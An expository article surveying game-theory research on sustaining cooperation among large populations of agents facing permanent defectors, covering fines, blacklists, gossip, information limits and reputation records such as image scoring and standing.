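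The lemma can be useful even when no action is pairwise dominant. Consider N firms that sell the same product at no cost, where the price is 1 minus their total output. Patient firms could collude by producing 1/2 in total and sharing a profit of 1/4 in every period. Suppose some firms instead always produce 1/(N + 1), the equilibrium quantity in a single encounter, perhaps because they don't know that the others are colluding. That quantity is not pairwise dominant, since a firm that produced more at the same price would earn more. But by the lemma, the committed firms still can't earn much more than the rest on average. If the number of committed firms is smooth, total industry profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows, however patient the firms are.

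### Why rewards fail and fines can work

Wolitzky calls his survey's account of random matching "somewhat revisionist" because he argues that collective punishment is not enough to sustain cooperation once agents are slightly uncertain about one another. A community then needs sanctions aimed at individuals, and the information and communication to support them. The theorem's anonymity assumption rules out such sanctions, but dropping the assumption does not always make cooperation possible.

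In their 2023 article, Sugaya and Wolitzky allow agents to treat particular individuals differently, while keeping the game and the prior symmetric. They replace pairwise dominance with a weaker condition, population dominance. An action is population dominant if an agent taking it earns more than the population average, by an amount at least proportional to the share of agents doing something else. If permanent defectors take such an action and the distribution of their number is smooth, the same bound applies, so rational agents in a large population must almost always take that action too.

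One example is a public good that agents can support with private payments. Suppose that working costs an agent 1 and produces benefits worth 3, spread evenly over the other members of a population of 1,000. If 950 agents work and 50 shirk, a worker earns about 1.85 and a shirker about 2.85. Now suppose the workers reward one another. Each pays 2 to other workers and receives 2 from them, while shirkers receive none of these rewards.

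A worker still earns 1.85, because the workers fund the rewards. By shirking, Carol would lose a reward of 2, but she would save the 2 she pays out and the cost of working. Larger rewards would not help, because the payments would have to grow by the same amount. If some workers received more than they paid, others would receive less than they paid and have a stronger reason to shirk. The workers could threaten to stop working, but that would hurt them as much as the shirkers. In the formal version, a small part of each payment is lost in transfer. Shirking and paying nobody is then population dominant, and the public good fails even if everyone can see every action and payment.

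A compulsory fine removes this obstacle. If the population can take 2 from each agent that does not work, a shirker earns 0.85, less than a worker's 1.85. Permanent defectors pay the fine every period, and rational agents work to avoid it. Unlike a voluntary reward, a fine can push a shirker below the population average without lowering everyone else's payoff as much.

Some field evidence suggests that sanctions on non-contributors matter. In a study Wolitzky describes, Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty examined primary schools and wells in rural western Kenya. More ethnically diverse areas had lower school funding and worse-maintained wells, and their school committees recorded fewer sanctions and less verbal pressure against people who did not contribute. Miguel and Gugerty attribute the difference to the difficulty of applying social sanctions across ethnic groups. This fits the theory,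 but the comparison doesn't test whether uncertainty about committed defectors reduced cooperation.

Rewards can work if somebody outside the group reliably pays them. Suppose a separate group of principals can pay the agents to work. If each principal has an independent chance of being committed to paying nothing, the theorem applies to the principals too, and in a large population nearly all of them refuse to pay. The agents then have no reason to work. If everyone knows that the principals are rational, or if there is one principal with enough money, an equilibrium exists in which the principals pay for work and every rational agent works.

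Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If everyone observes all actions, sufficiently patient rational agents can sustain an equilibrium outcome that gives them more than permanent defectors get and more than the minimum they could be forced to accept. In period 1, every rational agent reveals itself by doing something a permanent defector would not do, and the agents then treat anyone who did not do so as a permanent defector. Carol wanted the population to count her as a defector in the anonymous game, but here that would hurt her.

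Much therefore depends on whether a defector can be excluded from the benefits that cooperators create. Suppose agents recognise their partners, and helping a partner costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Each act of help also gives an amount X to every other member of the population. A defector who is never helped still receives X each time, while the average member receives

X + (3 − 1 − 2X)/N.

If X is above 1, the defector gains more than the average member from every act of help, so always defecting is population dominant and cooperation fails in large populations. If X is below 1, the other agents can keep a defector's gains below the average by helping one another and refusing to help the defector. They can then sustain cooperation if they see all actions and are patient enough, and larger populations do not require more patience.

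## Remembering partners and passing on information

Agents who can recognise one another and see everything that happens can exclude permanent defectors from cooperation. Agents usually see much less. In this section, they recognise their partners and remember how those partners treated them, but they learn about other pairs only if somebody tells them. Recognition alone is then enough to exclude permanent defectors in a small population, but agents in a large one also need to pass on information.

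### Treating each partner separately

The simplest way to use recognition is to play grim trigger separately with every other agent, so that Carol loses L only once to each permanent defector.

Suppose again that each agent has an independent probability z of being a permanent defector. When Carol first meets Bob, the discounted number of times she can expect to meet him again is δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)). She is willing to cooperate if

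δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ G + zL/(1 − z).

The last term reflects the risk that Bob is a permanent defector, and it is usually small. With 100 agents and both G and L at 1, as in all the examples in this section, Carol needs a δ of 0.9900 if there are no permanent defectors, 0.9905 if z is 5% and 0.9920 if z is 20%.

The size of the population matters far more. An agent cares about roughly the next 1/(1 − δ) periods and meets any particular partner about once every N periods, so (1 − δ)N is the ratio of the wait between meetings to how far ahead the agent looks. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that when this ratio is close to zero, separate relationships can support almost any payoffs that leave both partners better off than mutual defection. With 10,000 agents and a δ of 0.99, however, the ratio is 100. Carol cares about roughly the next hundred periods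 but will wait about 10,000 to meet Bob again. All her future meetings with him are worth about 0.01 to her today, while she can gain 1 by cheating him now.

### Why recognition alone fails in large populations

If Alice will not meet Bob again soon, other agents have to punish him for cheating her. In a population of rational agents, they could do this without knowing who he was, because contagion strategies work as long as (1 − δ) log N is small. But permanent defectors rule out collective punishment here, much as they did among anonymous agents, so the others have to find out that Bob cheated.

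Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that agents who can't communicate learn too late who has defected. If G, L and z stay fixed while (1 − δ)N grows without limit, the average payoff of rational agents falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium. Each encounter gives an agent one bit of information, since its partner either cooperates or defects. Agents could use their actions as a code. For example, Dan could defect against Carol in period 7 to tell her that Bob cheated him in period 6. But the code carries only one bit per period, and Carol has 9,999 other agents to keep track of. Monitoring N agents takes on the order of N bits, which take on the order of N periods to receive.

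Carol might not need a full record of everyone, though. Rough evidence about each agent could be enough to deter cheating, and the central step in the proof limits how good that evidence can be. Define an agent's influence on a record as the change in the probabilities of the record's contents when that agent is a permanent defector instead of a rational agent. (This is the same kind of distance as Δ in the previous section.) If the record has k bits and z is at most one half, the influences of all N agents add up to at most

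√(ln 2 × kN/z).

Voting helps explain the square root. If one bit depends on N independent votes, majority rule gives the voters the most influence, and each voter decides the result with probability about 1/√N. With k bits, dividing the voters into k equal groups and holding a majority vote in each raises this probability to about √(k/N). For example, with 100 bits and 10,000 agents, recording the types of 100 agents exactly and ignoring the rest gives an average influence of 1%. Using one bit to record the majority type in each group of 100 gives about 10%, and no other scheme does much better.

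The bound follows from how much information a record can hold. A record of k bits holds at most k bits of information about all N agents together. Because the agents' types are independent, the amounts of information about each agent add up to at most k bits, so the average is at most k/N bits per agent. Pinsker's inequality then limits an agent's influence to roughly the square root of the information about it.

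Each period adds two bits to an agent's record, its own action and its partner's. An agent that looks 1/(1 − δ) periods ahead therefore cares about records of around 2/(1 − δ) bits, on which the average agent's influence is of the order of 1/√((1 − δ)N). Carol will cooperate only if others later treat her better than they would treat a permanent defector, and they can respond only to what their records reveal about her. Combining these steps gives a ceiling:

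share of periods in which a rational agent cooperates ≤ (1 − z) × (1 + G)/min(G, L) × √(2 ln 2/(z(1 − δ)(N − 1))).

With z at 5%, the right-hand side is about 10/√((1 − δ)N). For 10,000 agents and a δ of 0.99, this is almost exactly 1, so the formula doesn't rule out any level of cooperation, even though separate grim triggers have already failed at that size. With the same δ, it caps cooperation at about 10% for a million agents and 1% for 100 million. The theorem describes the limit as populations become very large and doesn't settle what happens at intermediate sizes. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that some cooperation is possible if (1 − δ)N stays constant as the population grows.

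More information about the population as a whole would help only to a limited extent. If each agent also receives K extra bits per period, such as the latest actions of K agents chosen at random, cooperation still vanishes when (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit. With δ held constant, any fixed K therefore becomes too small as the population grows. This result requires that the extra bits not depend on whom the agent is about to meet. If each agent could look up its next partner's standing, one bit would be enough to make cooperation possible in a population of any size.

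The bound also assumes that agents' types are independent. If types are linked, a single observation can reveal something about many agents, and the bound weakens as the links get stronger. The theorem does not cover agents that defect by mistake with some fixed probability each period. How patient such agents would have to be in a large population is still an open question.

### Blacklists

Partners may also be able to exchange messages before they act. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and need not be true. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simpler arrangement, each agent keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected against a rational agent. Partners share their lists at the start of every encounter and add any new names to their own. A rational agent defects against a partner on its list and cooperates with anyone else. If an unlisted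 partner defects, the agent adds that partner to its list.

Suppose Bob cheats Alice in period 1. She tells her partner in period 2, both of them tell their partners in period 3, and the news spreads the way defection did under the contagion strategy. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if every agent starts with a piece of news, everyone is very likely to know every piece after a number of periods proportional to log N. This holds even though agents don't pass on news about themselves, so Alice's news still spreads if Bob keeps quiet about cheating her.

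Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that talk helps agents learn who defected, but doesn't help the population learn any sooner that somebody has. Knowing who it was lets agents stop cooperating with the defector and keep cooperating with the others.

With 10,000 agents and a δ of 0.99, (1 − δ) ln N is about 0.09, compared with 100 for (1 − δ)N. If Bob cheats everyone he meets from period 1, more than half of the population knows about him by period 14, and about 99.9% by period 17. With z at 5%, his total discounted payoff is about 23, compared with about 94 if he stays honest, so he would lose three quarters of his future income by cheating. When only Alice punished him, he lost about 0.01.

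| Population (δ = 0.99, z = 5%) | (1 − δ)N | Ceiling on cooperation without talk | (1 − δ) ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | none | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10% | 0.14 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1% | 0.18 |

Blacklists also reduce the harm that permanent defectors do. If Carol played grim trigger separately with each of 10,000 agents, she would lose L to each of about 500 defectors before she knew them all. With blacklists, the population identifies nearly all of them within about the first 17 periods, and Carol's total expected loss to defectors she hasn't yet heard about is only about 0.6.

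Even if agents tell each other everything they know, at most 2^t of them can learn of a defection within t periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky use this limit to show that cooperation fails even with communication if the population is large enough, roughly when N is exponentially larger than 1/(1 − δ). Few populations are that large. For eight billion agents with a δ of 0.99, (1 − δ) ln N is still only about 0.23.

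Agents can trade with some partners and talk to others, at different times. Traders might do business every day and exchange news at a weekly market, for example. Cooperation is still possible if they trade often and news spreads soon enough that they still care about the consequences. Talk adds little if they usually meet the same trading partner many times between conversations.

### Why the simple blacklist is only approximately stable

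The blacklist arrangement is an approximate Nash equilibrium. An agent may gain by departing from it, but the expected gain per period, judged before play begins, is at most a small amount that approaches zero as (1 − δ) log N does.

One flaw in the blacklist is easy to repair. If Bob is a rational agent who has cheated, Carol is supposed to defect against him, but doing so would put her on the blacklist too, because Bob is rational. In a draft of the article, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suggest listing only agents that defect against a partner who is cooperating at the time.

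A more serious problem arises when nearly everyone is a permanent defector. This is extremely unlikely in a large population with a z of 5%, but an exact equilibrium has to specify what a rational agent would do even then. Suppose Carol has seen and heard of so many defections that she believes Dan is the only other rational agent. She will meet him about once every 9,999 periods, and with a δ of 0.99 their next meeting is worth practically nothing to her, so she should defect against him even though he isn't on her list.

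If agents follow a rule to stop cooperating once they learn that too few others are rational, Carol also has to consider what Dan has heard. He may think that rational agents are scarce, or think that she thinks so, and in either case he may be about to defect. These doubts can end cooperation even when nobody believes that rational agents are scarce.

### Checking that enough agents are rational

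Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with a more elaborate arrangement, which is an exact sequential equilibrium. Rational agents all cooperate in period 1 and permanent defectors don't, so each agent's action in that period reveals its type, though at first only to its partner.

The rest of the game consists of long blocks. At the start of each block, all agents defect for a while and use their conversations to work out who cooperated in period 1. If the number who did is below a threshold, all agents defect for the whole block. The threshold can be any fixed share of the population below 1 − z, for example half of all agents when z is 5%. If enough agents cooperated, those agents cooperate with one another for most of the block, pausing to report what they have seen.

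If Carol is unlucky in her conversations and doesn't learn that there are enough rational agents, she can defect without fear of punishment. The others will later work out what she had and hadn't heard and excuse her defection as justified. She doesn't need to guess what Dan believes about her beliefs, so the doubts that threatened the simple blacklist don't arise.

The arrangement assigns the job of punishing by placing the agents in a ring and giving each one control over the next one's future payoff. If Carol controls Dan's payoff, she chooses at the start of a block whether he is in good or bad standing, and the others treat him accordingly. She chooses at random, with odds that depend on how he behaved in the previous block. Her own payoff is the same whichever she picks, so she has no reason to depart from those odds.

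With these strategies, agents can achieve a wide range of payoffs whenever (1 − δ) log N is close enough to zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky say the strategies are too complicated to be a literal description of real behaviour, and they leave open whether something simpler could work as an exact equilibrium. Blacklists are much closer to what people do, and the result suggests that cooperation is possible despite the weakness of blacklists in very unlikely situations.

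### How much agents have to be able to say

A blacklist needs one bit for each agent, on the list or off it, so there are 2^N possible lists. A much smaller vocabulary, such as "I was cheated recently" or "things are going well", is not enough in large populations, by the argument about information. A message chosen from M possibilities carries log₂ M bits, so a limited vocabulary adds only a few bits per period. Cooperation therefore vanishes if (1 − δ)N grows much faster than log₂ M.

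Each conversation must carry at least on the order of (1 − δ)N bits. With 10,000 agents and a δ of 0.99, this is on the order of 100 bits, far fewer than a complete list would need. But unless agents become more patient almost as fast as the population grows, the number of bits must grow nearly in proportion to N, and the number of possible messages must grow exponentially. Sugaya and Wolitzky are careful to claim only that cooperation requires a means of communication rich enough for agents to gossip about named individuals, not that agents must do so.

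The full list would take up 1.25 kilobytes for 10,000 agents and 125 kilobytes for a million. People could hardly recite such a list to everyone they met, but a computer could send it easily. Actions can also carry messages if they are detailed enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite bidders in American spectrum auctions in the 1990s, who passed information to one another in the last digits of their bids.

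### Lies, false accusations and silence

The obvious objection is that agents may lie. In the simple arrangement, Carol has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, because her report affects only how others treat the agents on her list. A small grudge or a wish to see a business rival excluded could therefore be enough to make her lie. Because agents never remove names from their lists, one false accusation could permanently exclude an honest agent from cooperation within about 17 periods.

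The exact equilibrium has a better defence, in which agents pass on their own observations together with the names of everyone who has relayed each piece of news. Dan might tell Erin that Alice told him that Bob cheated her in period 5. To judge how Bob behaved, agents use only reports that didn't pass through him, so he can't block or alter the news about himself. Every encounter also has two witnesses, which according to Sugaya and Wolitzky means that no agent acting alone can change what the others conclude about its encounters.

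Carol also gains nothing by lying about Dan, because under this arrangement her payoff doesn't depend on whether he is rewarded or punished. Two separate articles in 1998, one by Olivier Compte and the other by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, introduced this way of encouraging honest reports. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that the need for honesty doesn't limit cooperation in their model.

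That conclusion depends on some generous assumptions about the permanent defectors. In the simple arrangement, they cheat everyone they meet but pass on accurate blacklists. In both arrangements, a defector can't get better treatment by changing what it says. But if defectors said whatever they liked, the rational agents' strategies might no longer be optimal. In the 2020 draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the defectors as selfish but "not malevolent".

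Malicious agents could do far more harm. Among 10,000 agents with a z of 5%, about 500 are permanent defectors. If each of them put 19 different honest agents on its blacklist, the simple arrangement would soon exclude all 9,500. Having two witnesses to every encounter and separate chains of reports protects against one liar, but may not protect against many liars who support one another's stories. Sugaya and Wolitzky name dishonest and malicious reporting as a problem for future research.

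Even an honest victim may prefer not to report being cheated. Ali and Miller (2022) let traders choose what to communicate and ask when they will truthfully report who has cheated them. Suppose Alice has only a few trading partners, and Bob, one of the most important, cheats her. If she tells Carol, Carol learns that Alice has lost much of her future business and therefore has less to lose by cheating. Carol might then agree only to a smaller trade. Alice may do better by keeping quiet, agreeing to a large trade with Carol and cheating her.

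Ali and Miller find that when both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, traders will tell the truth only if the volume of trade is low. The problem disappears when only one side is tempted. A buyer who has already paid cannot cheat the seller, so she has no reason to hide that an earlier seller cheated her. The traders can then do as much business as they could if everyone had to tell the truth. This is a reason to have one side move first, or to have a court or other outside body guarantee that side's performance.

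In a population of 10,000 matched at random, losing one partner hardly changes Alice's prospects, so this reason for silence is probably weak there. It matters more in a market where each trader depends on a few others. Separate relationships are also more likely to work in such a market, because the same partners meet often.

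## Reputation from past actions and records

Agents can also learn about a stranger without gossip or blacklists by looking up its past actions, as buyers do when they check a seller's reviews. One reliable bit of information about the next partner would be enough to support cooperation, but it is hard to get that bit from a list of past actions. Suppose Carol sees that Alice defected in her last encounter. Alice may be a permanent defector, or she may be an honest agent who defected against Bob because he cheats everyone. If Carol punishes every defection, honest agents have a reason not to punish Bob. If she excuses Alice without knowing whom Alice met, Bob can use the same excuse.

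### Labels, images and standing

Kandori's answer was to give every agent a public label. All agents start out good, and an agent becomes bad if it defects against a good partner. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, so Alice keeps her good label when she defects against Bob, who has a bad label. Robert Sugden had described a similar rule in 1986. Rules of this kind are called standing.

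Under image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, an agent looks at its partner's past actions and defects if it finds too many defections, whoever they were against. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, point out that this gives Alice no reason to treat Bob differently because of his past defections, since her future partners will look at her image and not at his. If she gives up the same amount by cooperating with any partner, and protecting her image is worth that sacrifice, she should cooperate with Bob too. She is willing to defect against him and cooperate with others only if she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

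A stricter rule, stern-judging, also penalises agents for helping partners with bad reputations. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged in an evolutionary model where selection acted on both groups and individuals. The table compares how each rule affects Alice's reputation.

| What Alice does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
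| Cooperates with a good partner | Improves | Improves | Good |
| Defects against a good partner | Worsens | Worsens | Bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Improves | No change | Bad |
| Defects against a bad partner | Worsens | No change | Good |

Standing and stern-judging solve Carol's problem if somebody keeps the labels up to date. Otherwise, Carol can judge Alice only if she knows whether Bob was bad, which depends on how he treated his own partners and whether they were good, and so on without end. Agents must also agree on who is good and who is bad. If Carol has heard nothing about Bob, she will mistake Alice's justified defection for an unjustified one.

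### A small sample of past actions

Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that agents can sustain cooperation without labels if they see everything their partner has done, even without knowing to whom. His equilibria are "belief-free", meaning every agent is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If G and L are both 1 and δ is 0.9, agents cooperate with anyone who cooperated last period and defect with a probability of about 56% against anyone who defected. An agent that defects gains 1 now and loses 0.9 × 0.56 × 2 ≈ 1 next period. Because Carol is indifferent, she is willing to punish Alice with exactly the required probability.

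Defecting gains Carol G against a cooperator and L against a defector. If G and L differ, she stops being indifferent between cooperating and defecting as soon as she learns something about what her partner will do. A few committed agents are enough to cause this, because their presence makes an agent's past actions useful for predicting its next one.

Heller and Mohlin work out what can replace these equilibria. They assume an infinite population, in which contagion strategies cannot work, and agents patient enough to care only about their average payoff per period. Before each encounter, an agent sees k of its partner's past actions, drawn at random from the partner's whole history. Its strategy can depend only on how many of those k actions were defections. A small share of agents are committed to fixed strategies, at least one of which mixes cooperation with defection, so every possible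 sample sometimes occurs. Heller and Mohlin then look for equilibria that survive as the share of committed agents shrinks towards zero.

Permanent mutual defection always survives. Whether cooperation does too depends on which of G and L is larger. Suppose Carol expects her partner to defect with probability x. By defecting herself she gains

G + x(L − G)

now, and she adds a defection to her own history. The damage to her reputation is the same whoever the partner is, because later observers see only what she did.

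If G is larger than L, defecting is most tempting against partners who are likely to cooperate. When G is 1.6 and L is 1, Carol gains 1.6 by defecting against a partner who always cooperates, but only 1.3 by defecting against one who defects half the time. If another defection on her record lowers her future payoff by 1.5, she does best to defect against the first partner and cooperate with the second.

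All rational agents face the same incentives, so they treat partners with bad records at least as well as partners with good ones. An agent that always defects therefore receives at least as much cooperation as anyone else and also gains G or L in every encounter. Heller and Mohlin prove that always defecting is the only equilibrium in this case, however large k is. The proof needs only a mild condition on the committed agents, which ensures that not everyone in the population defects equally often. The result covers the earlier example, where G is 1 and L is 0.5.

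The result is weaker if agents can also base their choices on their own experience and the date. Heller and Mohlin consider a version in which agents discount future payoffs, see their partner's most recent actions, and can follow any strategy. There, they rule out full cooperation when G exceeds L, but not partial cooperation.

### Forgiving one defection but not two

If L is larger than G, Carol gains most from defecting against partners who are likely to defect, and these are the partners she is supposed to punish. Heller and Mohlin show that full cooperation is then possible if agents see at least two past actions, and that essentially one pattern of behaviour supports it. Agents cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, they defect with an average probability q strictly between 0 and 1.

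Agents must sometimes punish a single defection. If they never did, Alice could defect once in every 100 encounters. With k = 2, a partner would see two defections in her sample only about once in 10,000 encounters, so she would almost never be punished.

Agents who see a single defection must not always punish it either. Each defection appears, on average, in the samples of k future partners. If all of them responded by defecting, each defection would lead to k more, and with k of 2 or more, defection would spread through the whole population. The right q lies between these extremes, where an agent that sees one defection is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An agent that sees two or more is more suspicious and strictly prefers to defect.

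Heller and Mohlin give an example with G at 1, L at 3 and k at 2, in which the committed agents decide by tossing a coin. Suppose they make up 1% of the population. About 1.5% of partners then show exactly one defection, and a third of these are coin-tossers. The others are rational agents who were punishing somebody. A partner with one visible defection will therefore defect with a probability of 1/6, and defecting against it gains

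5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 4/3.

The new defection will appear in two later samples on average. Each observer responds with probability q, and each response reduces the agent's payoff by 1 + L, or 4. The expected loss is 8q, so q must be 1/6.

One sixth of the rational agents could therefore be strict, defecting whenever they see a single defection, while the rest wait for two. Strict agents do better than the others when they make up less than a sixth and worse when they make up more, so the population returns to this mixture under any process in which the more successful strategy gradually spreads.

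In this example, each defection causes an average of 2 × 1/6, or 1/3, further defections by observers who saw only one defection, so the chain reaction dies out. Rational agents end up defecting in about 0.5% of their encounters. A permanent defector gains nothing, because every partner sees two defections and defects too, without anyone having to remember the defector or gossip about it.

Heller and Mohlin show that the equilibrium also holds when there are observation errors, whichever strategies the committed agents follow. If agents can give up a little payoff to exchange messages before they play, cooperation becomes the only stable outcome when L exceeds G and k is at least 2. When G exceeds L, the population has no stable state with these messages and occasionally switches between cooperation and defection.

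### When agents see one past action

When k is 1, a permanent defector looks the same as an agent that has defected once. Observers don't always respond to a defection they see, so a permanent defector still earns 1 + G from some of its partners. According to Heller and Mohlin, cooperation can then survive only if G is less than both 1 and L.

Even then it depends on how the committed agents behave. If they all defect with the same probability r, whatever they see, working through the payoffs gives the condition

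r > G.

When G is 0.5, cooperation survives committed agents that defect 90% of the time but collapses with ones that defect only 30% of the time. A visible defection is a better warning when committed agents defect more often, so observers respond to it more harshly, which keeps rational agents cooperating.

### When observers see only that a match went wrong

Observers often can't tell who was to blame for a failed deal. A buyer says the goods never arrived, the seller says the buyer never paid, and checking would cost more than the deal was worth. Heller and Mohlin model this by letting agents see only whether each sampled match ended in mutual cooperation or in conflict, where at least one side defected.

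An advantage of this is that if Bob is going to defect anyway, Alice loses nothing by defecting too, because the match will count as a conflict whatever she does. But if she cooperates and Bob cheats her, the conflict goes on her record as well as his.

Let p be the chance that one conflict on an agent's record leads a later partner to defect against it. (If observers see k matches and respond to a single conflict with probability q, p is kq.) An agent that cheats a cooperator gains G and loses 1 + L each time a later partner responds, so deterrence requires

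p ≥ G/(1 + L).

Each defection against a cooperator marks two agents, and each mark produces p further defections. One defection therefore leads to 2p more, and defection grows whenever 2p is above 1. Cooperation can survive only if the response is strong enough to deter cheating but too weak to spread, which requires

G < (1 + L)/2.

If G is 1 and L is 2, p must be at least 1/3 to deter defection. At that level, each defection leads to about 0.67 others, so 100 defections would lead to fewer than two at the tenth step. The equilibrium p is somewhat higher because some partners with a conflict on their record really will defect, but Heller and Mohlin prove that an equilibrium exists with p below 1/2.

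With G at 1.6 and L at 1, p must be at least 0.8, so each defection leads to at least 1.6 others. At that minimum rate, 100 defections would become about 11,000 after ten steps in a large enough population. A weaker response would stop the spread, but agents would then gain by defecting. Defection again spreads by contagion, although no agent intends to punish the whole community. Each observer responds to one partner's record, and half of the records it responds to belong to victims.

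### Why full information can be worse than less

Heller and Mohlin find that the condition on G stays the same even when observers can see what both sides did. Carol can now see that Bob defected against a cooperator, but she still doesn't know why. He may be a committed agent, or he may have been punishing a partner with a bad record who happened to cooperate.

When G is above (1 + L)/2, the second explanation is more likely. Deterrence requires p above 1/2, and each unprovoked defection by a committed agent then sets off a chain of p + p² + p³ + … punishments, which adds up to p/(1 − p). When p is 0.8, this total is 4, so four out of five agents that defected alone against a cooperator are rational agents that were punishing another agent.

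Mutual defection becomes the worse sign, because it usually involves at least one committed agent. Carol therefore does best to defect against a partner whose record shows a mutual defection. But this penalises agents for defecting against defectors, and cooperation can't last unless they are free to do that.

The remedy is to hide some of the information. Suppose observers see what Bob did when his partner cooperated, but learn nothing about what he did when his partner defected. Defecting against a defector then leaves no trace, and being cheated leaves no mark on the victim. If Carol expects her partner to defect with probability x, her net gain from defecting is

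xL + (1 − x)(G − p(1 + L)).

If p is above G/(1 + L), this is negative when x is near 0 and positive when x is near 1, whichever of G and L is larger. Carol cooperates with partners she trusts and defects against the others. Each defection now marks only one agent, so the response dies out if p is below 1. There is always a p between G/(1 + L) and 1, because G is below 1 + L in every prisoner's dilemma considered here. Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation is an equilibrium for all these payoffs when observers see at least two matches.

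The table gives one example of each case, with k at 2 or more.

| Payoffs | Partner's actions | Conflicts only | Both sides' actions | Partner's actions against cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 1, L = 2 | Cooperation possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| G = 0.6, L = 0.5 | Fails | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| G = 2, L = 2.5 | Possible | Fails | Fails | Possible |
| G = 1.6, L = 1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Possible |

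A marketplace could apply the remedy by excluding from a seller's history any deal in which the buyer cheated. But this requires establishing that the buyer cheated, which nobody can do when observers see only conflicts.

### Whether committed agents help or harm

The literature is divided on whether committed agents are bad for cooperation, and Heller and Mohlin's results support both sides. Without committed agents, belief-free equilibria could sustain full cooperation in their model for any G and L. A few committed agents prevent this whenever G exceeds L and observers see only the partner's actions. When L exceeds G, the same agents give everyone else a reason to punish, because some agents really are unreliable and it is in an agent's own interest to heed a bad record. When G equals L, many cooperative arrangements are possible, including one by Francesc Dilmé that resembles tit-for-tat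 and survives committed agents. But Heller and Mohlin note that none of these arrangements is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of agents could do at least as well by deviating together.

In the reputation models that began with David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson in 1982, committed agents help because a patient agent can profit by imitating one if its partners see its whole history. In 2008, Jeffrey Ely, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described an opposite case, in which a long-lived agent faces partners who can decline to play. A bad type could also do anything the agent might do to attract them, so the agent's concern for its reputation leaves it with a low payoff.

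Much of the disagreement seems to come from what agents can see in each model. Permanent defectors do the most harm in Sugaya and Wolitzky's anonymous populations, where nobody can respond to a particular agent. Heller and Mohlin's agents can respond to their current partner, and a permanent defector whose record shows two defections harms almost nobody.

### Counting an agent's own defections

A random sample of an agent's past actions rarely includes a single old defection, so the agent is in effect forgiven. Credit files and online ratings, however, often keep the full history. Clark and colleagues study lifelong records in an infinite population whose members die at random and are replaced by newcomers. They assume that all rational agents follow the same strategy and that bad marks arise from errors, so their model contains no commitment types.

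In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, an agent's record is the number of times it has defected, plus a few cooperative acts that the system wrongly recorded as defections. A record is good if it is below a threshold K. Two agents cooperate if both have good records, and otherwise both defect. Agents don't consider why a partner defected, so an honest agent moves closer to K each time it defects to punish a partner with a bad record.

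Let μ be the share of agents with good records, and suppose that lives are long and errors rare. An agent one defection short of losing its good record can expect about μ/(1 − μ) more cooperative encounters before it meets a partner with a bad record. It is then supposed to defect, even though this ruins its own record. It will do so only if cooperating would cost more than the record is worth:

L > μ/(1 − μ), which means μ < L/(1 + L).

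A newborn agent has the opposite temptation, because it has many defections to spare. One defection costs it μ/(1 − μ) encounters only if it lives long enough to use up its allowance, which happens with a probability of 1 − μ. Its expected loss is therefore just μ, and it stays honest only if this is more than G. Together the two conditions give

G < μ < L/(1 + L).

Clark and colleagues show that these strategies can sustain cooperation when G is below L/(1 + L), and that the share of agents with good records can then reach L/(1 + L). With G at 0.5 and L at 2.5, that share can reach about 71%. Errors are extremely rare, and almost all of the remaining 29% lost their good records by punishing others. If G is 1 or more, these strategies fail for any L.

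A population's initial records can also affect how cooperative it becomes. In one of their examples, agents survive each period with a probability of 0.8, the system wrongly records 2% of cooperative acts, and the threshold K is 2. This population has three steady states. It settles at the most cooperative one if its initial records are good enough, and at the least cooperative one if they are bad enough.

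Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) show in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that cleverer strategies cannot do better with records of an agent's own actions if G is at least as large as L. In an equilibrium where each agent strictly prefers its action, two agents with identical records must act alike when they meet. If both cooperate, each gives up a gain of G to protect its record. Cooperating with a defector protects its record equally and loses only L, which is no larger than G, so each agent cooperates with everyone. If both defect, the same reasoning shows that each defects against everyone. Nobody's behaviour then depends on the partner's record, so a good record brings no benefit and every agent defects.

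If L is larger than G, nearly full cooperation is possible when G is small enough or when L exceeds G by a wide enough margin. Clark and colleagues require here that two partners never settle for an outcome when another self-enforcing one would suit both of them better. When G is large, cooperation depends on what they call supercooperators, agents who must, given their records, cooperate even with partners who will defect. Because supercooperators do not punish these partners, they add no defections to their own records, and a supply of them keeps too many records from going bad.

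### Recording what the partner did as well

A record can also include how each partner behaved towards the agent. For example, Airbnb users can look up the feedback a partner left about others, while eBay buyers see only what people said about the seller. Clark and colleagues show that with this extra information, almost everyone can cooperate for any G and L if lives are long and errors are rare.

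In one version, agents start in good standing and cooperate with others in good standing. Every other encounter should end in mutual defection. An agent keeps its good standing after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, loses it after any other outcome, and regains it after M mutual defections. Alice can defect against Bob without damaging her record, because the record shows that he defected too.

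This result is more hopeful than Heller and Mohlin's for the case where observers see both sides' actions. The difference probably comes from the sources of bad behaviour and the length of the record. Heller and Mohlin's observers see a few past matches and must guess whether the partner is committed. In the model with full records, both partners can work out each other's standing, and a past mutual defection does not help predict how an agent will behave next.

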